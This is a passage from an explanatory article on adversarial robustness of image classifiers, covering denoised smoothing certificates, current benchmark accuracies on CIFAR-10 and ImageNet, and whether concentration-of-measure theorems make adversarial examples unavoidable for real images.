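Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out, so researchers have trained them on such images. Another solution is to remove most of the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

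A larger σ means more noise, which allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable, so Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate holds as long as the choice of σ stays the same for every image within the radius, so they certify that choice too and take the smaller of the two radii. The two certificates' chances of error add up.

One such network covers a wide range of radii, but networks with a fixed σ are better at many of them. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Sun and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 45.27%, compared with 57.02% for the best fixed-σ network they tested. At a radius of 1.75, theirs is more accurate, with 8.83% compared with 7.32%.

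### The best current results

The table gives the strongest results from these papers. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on a network's true accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a better proof could raise it.

| Dataset and budget | Kind of result | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy within the budget | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
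| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, smoothing | 86.61% | 57.02% | Sun and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | Certified, Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Certified, Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Certified, Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
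| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Certified, smoothing | 74.4% | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Certified, Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The AutoAttack figures come from Bunzel's July 2026 survey, but the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more robust networks may exist elsewhere.

Current methods therefore leave many images vulnerable. On both datasets, AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for about one in five of the images that the leading ℓ∞ network normally classifies correctly.

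At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is 30 points higher than the best certified accuracy. This gap is the accuracy a defender currently gives up to get a proof of robustness. Because the two figures come from different networks, it doesn't measure how many images a single network is neither fooled by nor certified on.

The gap is wider for the usual ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers every such perturbation, but Sun and colleagues' network has such a certificate for only 8.83% of images. This is a low estimate of what is possible, because a method designed for ℓ∞ budgets wouldn't have to cover the whole ℓ2 ball.

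### Is complete removal impossible?

Several papers from 2018 argue that adversarial examples may be unavoidable in high dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that any set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to nearly all of the rest.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied data spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre, where the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose it mislabels 1% of the points on a sphere of radius √d. Any one coordinate of a random point is then approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, however large d is. If the mislabelled points form a cap at one end of the sphere, the cap starts about 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. For an error rate of μ, the share of points within a distance ε of the cap is roughly

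Φ(ε − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ))

Half of all points are therefore within 2.33 of an error, and 99% are within 4.65. In 3,072 dimensions, every point is 55 from the centre, so these distances are only about 4% and 8% of the radius. A cap is the best case for the defender, because any other error region of the same size is within a given distance of at least as many points.

Even a large reduction in the error rate helps only a little. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance that covers half of the points, from 2.33 to 4.75.

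*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended this argument to other concentrated distributions. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts and the classifier has a fixed error rate, an attacker can make the classifier err on nearly every input by changing on the order of √n parts.

Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, didn't assume any errors. They considered images in a cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and required that the data never be too densely packed. If the classifier assigns a class to less than half of the cube, and the images of that class are nowhere more than U times as dense as evenly spread ones, the share that it classifies correctly throughout an ℓ2 radius of ε is at most

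U·(1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε))

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the limit is only 0.6%.

### Do the assumptions fit real images?

These theorems describe classifiers that make some errors, as every trained image classifier does. A classifier that always returned the true label would have no adversarial examples. On the spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, for example, a classifier can check whether a point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre. Such a classifier makes no errors on the data, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer.

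The limit from Shafahi and colleagues applies even to a perfect classifier, but only because the true boundary between classes would be close to nearly every image. Crossing it would change the true label, so the altered image wouldn't be an adversarial example.

Real images aren't spread evenly either, and certified accuracy confirms this. Smoothing certifies 52.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, far above the 0.6% limit for evenly spread images. For the theorem to hold, the images of at least some classes must be about 86 times as dense in places as evenly spread ones. At a radius of 1.5, where the same network has a certified accuracy of 34.8%, the figure is about 4,000. (At most one of the 1,000 classes can fill half the cube, so the exception for large classes hardly matters.)

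Densities like these are easy to reach. If 100 pixel values were predictable from the others to within half of their range, the images would fill at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube, so their peak density would be at least 10³⁰ times that of a uniform distribution. With U that large, the theorem sets no useful limit on robustness at these radii.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove a related theorem that conflicts even more clearly with experiments on photographs. They assume that the points in a class fill a bounded region evenly, and show that a random perturbation √d times shorter than a typical point is enough, up to a constant factor, to push nearly all of them out. In a ball of radius √d, a random perturbation of length ε pushes out about

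2Φ(ε/2) − 1

of the points, or 95% when ε is 4. In the 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation 4% as long as a typical point would push out practically all of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random noise of that relative length to photographs, it changed CaffeNet's answer on only 10%.
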